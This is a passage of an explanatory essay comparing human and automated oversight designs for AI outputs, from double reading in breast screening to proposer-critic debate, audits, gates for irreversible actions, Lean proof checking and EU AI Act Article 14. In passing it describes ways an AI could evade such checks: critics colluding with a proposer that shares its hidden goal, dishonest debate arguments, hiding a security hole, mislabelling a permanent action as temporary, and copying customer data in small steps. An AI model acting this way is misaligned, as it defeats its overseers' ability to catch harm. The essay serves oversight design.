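Banks use a related arrangement called maker-checker, in which one employee enters a transaction and another authorises it. A clerk who wants to send the bank's money to himself therefore needs an accomplice. Amazon's cloud service lets a customer require more approvers, say three members of a team of five, before anyone opens a vault of backups.

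A single approver is the checker in a maker-checker system where the AI is the maker. But a bank's checker can often compare a payment with an invoice that the maker didn't write, while an AI's approver may have only the AI's own description of its work. Giving the approver an independent source of information could therefore help more than adding a second approver who reads the same description.

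### Second readers in breast screening

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on double checks, because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Even with two readers, the German programme finds only about 70% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If each radiologist independently missed 30% of cancers, and a suspicion from either were enough for a cancer to be found, the pair would miss only 9%. Part of the gap between 9% and the actual 30% comes from cancers that nobody could have seen at the time of screening. Both radiologists probably overlooked some of the others.

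The Swedish MASAI trial of 105,915 women tested an arrangement that needed fewer readings by radiologists. Half the women had the standard two readers. For the other half, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

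About 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That implies an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer, which is close to the measured reduction of 44.2%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening also found more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, without a significant rise in false alarms.

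A fall in interval cancers, those that appear between one screening and the next, is a better sign of improvement than a rise in cancers found, since some cancers would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference could be due to chance.

MASAI had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI, so it didn't measure how much a second radiologist adds. Its results suggest that a project can do better by sending a second person only the riskiest cases than by having two people read everything. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial, one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found about 2% fewer. The researchers judged both arrangements to be no worse than the standard reading by two radiologists.

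This evidence is encouraging for AI as a second checker, but an AI that reads mammograms isn't checking another AI's work. If a project uses one AI to check another's plans, both may come from the same company and have been trained on much of the same text. They may then share blind spots, as Iyengar's AI judges often did.

### One team proposes, another attacks

A critic can help an approver more than a second reader can if the critic knows things that both readers would miss. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using critics this way. He imagined an employer whose staff are much cleverer than she is. If she rewards a team for proposing plans she likes, the team will look for plans that convince her, whether or not the plans work. So she hires another team and rewards it for convincing her that the plan is bad.

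Christiano would like the critics to be smarter than the proposers, have more time, and see as much as possible of how the proposers reached their plan. If both teams are AIs, they might share the same internal state, which would make it very hard for one to mislead the employer without the other detecting it.

Clever critics can find something wrong with almost any plan. They may exaggerate, frighten the employer, or insist that a problem is real but too subtle to explain. Christiano suggests that the employer could sometimes declare a tie, dropping the plan without rewarding the critics. Critics would gain less from raising vague doubts.

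Suppose a critic persuades the approver from the earlier example to refuse 80% of the harmful outputs she would otherwise have approved, and 20% of the acceptable ones. She now approves 2% of harmful outputs and 72% of acceptable ones. More harmful outputs get through than with a fully independent second approver, but fewer than with one who shares half of the first approver's misses. However, the critic's objections also lead her to refuse many acceptable outputs.

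The critics may hold back criticism of a plan they want the employer to adopt. This is a serious worry if both teams are copies of one AI with the same hidden goal. Christiano proposes making each team care more about the reward for winning than about whether the employer uses the plan, but that may be hard if the plan would give the AI control of something valuable.

Retries are a risk here too, because a team that can revise its plan after each defeat may learn to write plans whose flaws the critics can't explain. Christiano would hire new proposers for each round, so that no team could benefit from having lost an earlier one. He would also trust a plan that survives criticism more if its proposers hadn't designed it to resist those particular critics.

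In AI debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. People who judged the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, so the judges had some facts they could rely on. A Last Judge would have no finished story for anyone to check quotations against.

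A dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many steps that an honest opponent can't find the bad one in time. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a new form of debate removes this advantage, as long as small errors in the steps don't change the conclusion too much. The same year, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI could successfully oversee one rated 400 Elo points higher, a gap at which the stronger player in chess should win about ten games in eleven. Their estimates were about 52% for a debate game, but only 10% for a game where the stronger AI hid a security hole in a program.

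Adversarial review can work with an information barrier if the critic is an AI that has no other contact with the team. The approver would hear the objections without another person seeing the output. But this review would remove one advantage of a veto, because she would have to follow an argument between two systems that may both argue better than she does.

### Checking afterwards

An auditor lets the AI act and examines a sample of its actions later. She can judge what an action did, which is often much easier than predicting what it will do. For example, she can see that a report had the wrong totals or that a customer complained. Nobody is waiting for her answer, so she can also spend an hour on one action that looks odd.

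The drawback is the harm that happens before the auditor finds the problem. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and an update makes 1% of them harmful. Each evening, the auditor picks 50 actions at random and recognises 90% of the harmful ones she sees. She has a 36% chance of finding the problem each day, so it takes her nearly three days on average. By then the agent has taken about 27 harmful actions.

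Audit works best when mistakes are small and reversible, and when the project can pause the agent as soon as it finds a pattern of mistakes. Somebody can fix a badly formatted spreadsheet, but if the agent has paid a fraudster, the company may have lost the money. The auditor also needs records that the agent can't alter.

A monitor that watches the agent as it works can shorten the delay. Anthropic's automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. A monitor can check every action without the fatigue a human reviewer would have, and the auditor can then study a sample of what it let through. That sample tests the monitor as well as the agent, provided the auditor and the monitor don't miss the same things.

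An audit cannot replace the Last Judge, because she rules on a single irreversible decision and an audit afterward would come too late. But before she reads the AI's forecast of the whole future, she could use an audit of its earlier, smaller decisions to learn how often its forecasts had been wrong.

### Gates for actions nobody can undo

A project can let an AI take reversible actions without approval and have the approver review only the irreversible ones. An approver who spent ten seconds on each of 1,000 actions would need almost three hours. In Anthropic's study of AI agents, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, she would review only eight of the 1,000 and could spend more than 20 minutes on each in the same total time.

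A selective gate, which sends the approver fewer prompts, only helps if she uses the extra time well. In Yan's experiment, people who received fewer prompts were no more careful with them. The gate should therefore also help her review each request, for example by providing a list of the files a command will delete or access to a colleague who knows the database.

Something also has to decide which actions the approver sees. If a sorting program flags 95% of the dangerous irreversible actions, and the approver catches 90% of those, together they stop about 86%. The 5% that the program misses go ahead without her knowledge. The AI that proposes the actions shouldn't do the sorting, since it could avoid review by describing a permanent change as temporary.

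Some harm also comes from many small steps. An agent might copy one customer's details each day, and each copy might look routine. A selective gate that sorts actions one at a time would miss this, so it still needs an auditor who reviews longer stretches of work.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats approval gates as one part of the software that surrounds an AI agent, along with isolated environments and permission rules. Designers can reduce the number of gates by making more actions reversible. For example, if an agent works on a copy of a user's files, deleting a file from the copy does no lasting damage, and the user only has to approve replacing the originals with the agent's version.

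### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can check work that no single approver could read. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program for writing theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks every logical step and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow. This matters because AI can produce wrong proofs that look right. In the First Proof challenge in 2026, language models quickly wrote dozens of solutions to research questions. A few were correct, but most contained subtle errors.

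Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a far larger case. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean, producing about 43.1 million lines. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than 16 months to finish.

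The project found problems in the published proof even though it had already been through ordinary human review. Most were minor, such as typing errors or a missing assumption, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published one. A careful reader might have found any one of these, but a single reader would probably not have found them all.

The kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people must still confirm that the statement is the right one. Suppose a careless programmer adds an assumption that the group has fewer than zero elements. No such group exists, so Lean will accept a valid but worthless proof that every such group is on the list. It will also accept a proof that none of them is.

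The classification says that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. It is harder to state than many theorems because someone has to define all these objects correctly. Carneiro and Commelin (2024), two experts on Lean, discussed online how to do this. Carneiro disliked definitions such as "the simple group with this enormous number of elements", which may be true but aren't much help. Commelin wrote that even if AI produced the proofs, "we still want to do the statement by hand".

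The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier to check, since it fits on one line. Anthropic says people wrote only that line of the code when its AI agents proved the theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that the agents finished in 11 days, although people had expected the job to take years. A single approver could check one familiar line very well. This may be the most favourable division of labour in AI oversight, because Lean checks millions of lines and the approver has to check only the part she understands.

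A proof checker can approve an AI's output only where someone can state precisely what counts as success. For example, it could require a proof that a program never writes outside one folder, and no program that broke this rule would pass. It would also reject useful programs until somebody had written a complete proof for them. Nobody has a formal definition of a good future, and if the programmers had one that they trusted, they would have much less need for a Last Judge.

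### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most prominent legal rules on human oversight of AI. They cover "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

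The article gives the overseer more power than a veto, but it doesn't usually require her to approve each action in advance. A company could let a system act by itself while somebody watches, as long as she can step in. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. That is sensible, but a person can know that she tends to trust a machine too much and still do it.

The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. To see why, suppose a camera scans 50,000 faces at a stadium, and ten belong to people on a watch list. If the system recognises nine of them but also wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the other faces, 50 of its 59 matches are wrong. One approver with the usual error rates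 would confirm five innocent people. Two independent approvers would confirm about one innocent person in every two such events, but they would also miss one person on the watch list whom a single approver would have confirmed.

Two people who compare the same blurred photographs may well make the same mistake, so the real gain is probably smaller. A passage in the Act's introduction, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The two-person check also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the fields where a wrong match could do the most harm.

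None of these requirements applies yet. According to the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

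The delay is partly because the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament has since updated, says that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Even with standards, it will be difficult to tell whether a company's human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments. An inspector with a checklist can easily confirm that there is a stop button or that the overseer has had training. Finding out whether the overseer would press the button at the right time requires giving her faulty outputs and seeing what she does. Such experiments cost much more, and their results may not hold after a software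 update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. The experiments seem well worth the money for a system that decides who gets a job or a loan.

### When one approver is the better choice

One approver is often the best choice when a project needs an answer quickly. Suppose each person on call has an independent 90% chance of answering within ten minutes. One approver would then answer in time for 90% of urgent outputs, but two required approvers would both do so for only 81%. If speed is all that matters, the project can call two people and let whoever answers first decide, which raises the figure to 99% with the error rates of a single approver. The first answer must be final, though, or people will keep asking until someone approves.

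One approver also has an advantage when an output would be dangerous if leaked. If each reader has a 2% chance of leaking a recipe for a virus, having five readers instead of one raises the risk of a leak to almost 10%. A project might reasonably accept more errors of judgement to keep that risk lower. It could still add an AI critic or a computer check, since neither needs another human reader.

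One approver may be enough for low-stakes, reversible decisions because a second would cost more than the mistakes she prevented. Many of these decisions don't need an approver at all.

| Design | What it needs | Error it mainly reduces | Main cost | Where it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single approver | One person who can recognise a bad output | False approvals, compared with no check | Nobody corrects her mistakes | Urgent decisions, and outputs that are dangerous to read |
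| Two required yeses | Two people who miss different things | False approvals | More false vetoes and delay | Rare decisions where a false approval would be disastrous |
| Either yes is enough | Two people who miss different things | False vetoes | More false approvals | Good ideas that are easy to reject and cheap to try |
| Majority of three | Three people who miss different things | Both | More staff time and more people who know the output | Important decisions with time for discussion |
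| Proposer and critic | A critic with no reason to help the proposer | False approvals | Good outputs lost to clever objections | Complicated plans with flaws that a critic can demonstrate |
| Monitoring and later audit | Reliable records and a way to undo mistakes | False vetoes, since nothing waits | Harm before anyone notices | Large numbers of small, reversible actions |
| Gate for irreversible actions only | A reliable way to sort actions | False vetoes on routine work, and false approvals if the approver uses the extra time well | Dangerous actions that the sorting misses | AI agents that do mostly routine work |
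| Machine check | A precise statement of what counts as success | False approvals | The work of writing a formal proof | Mathematics and some software |
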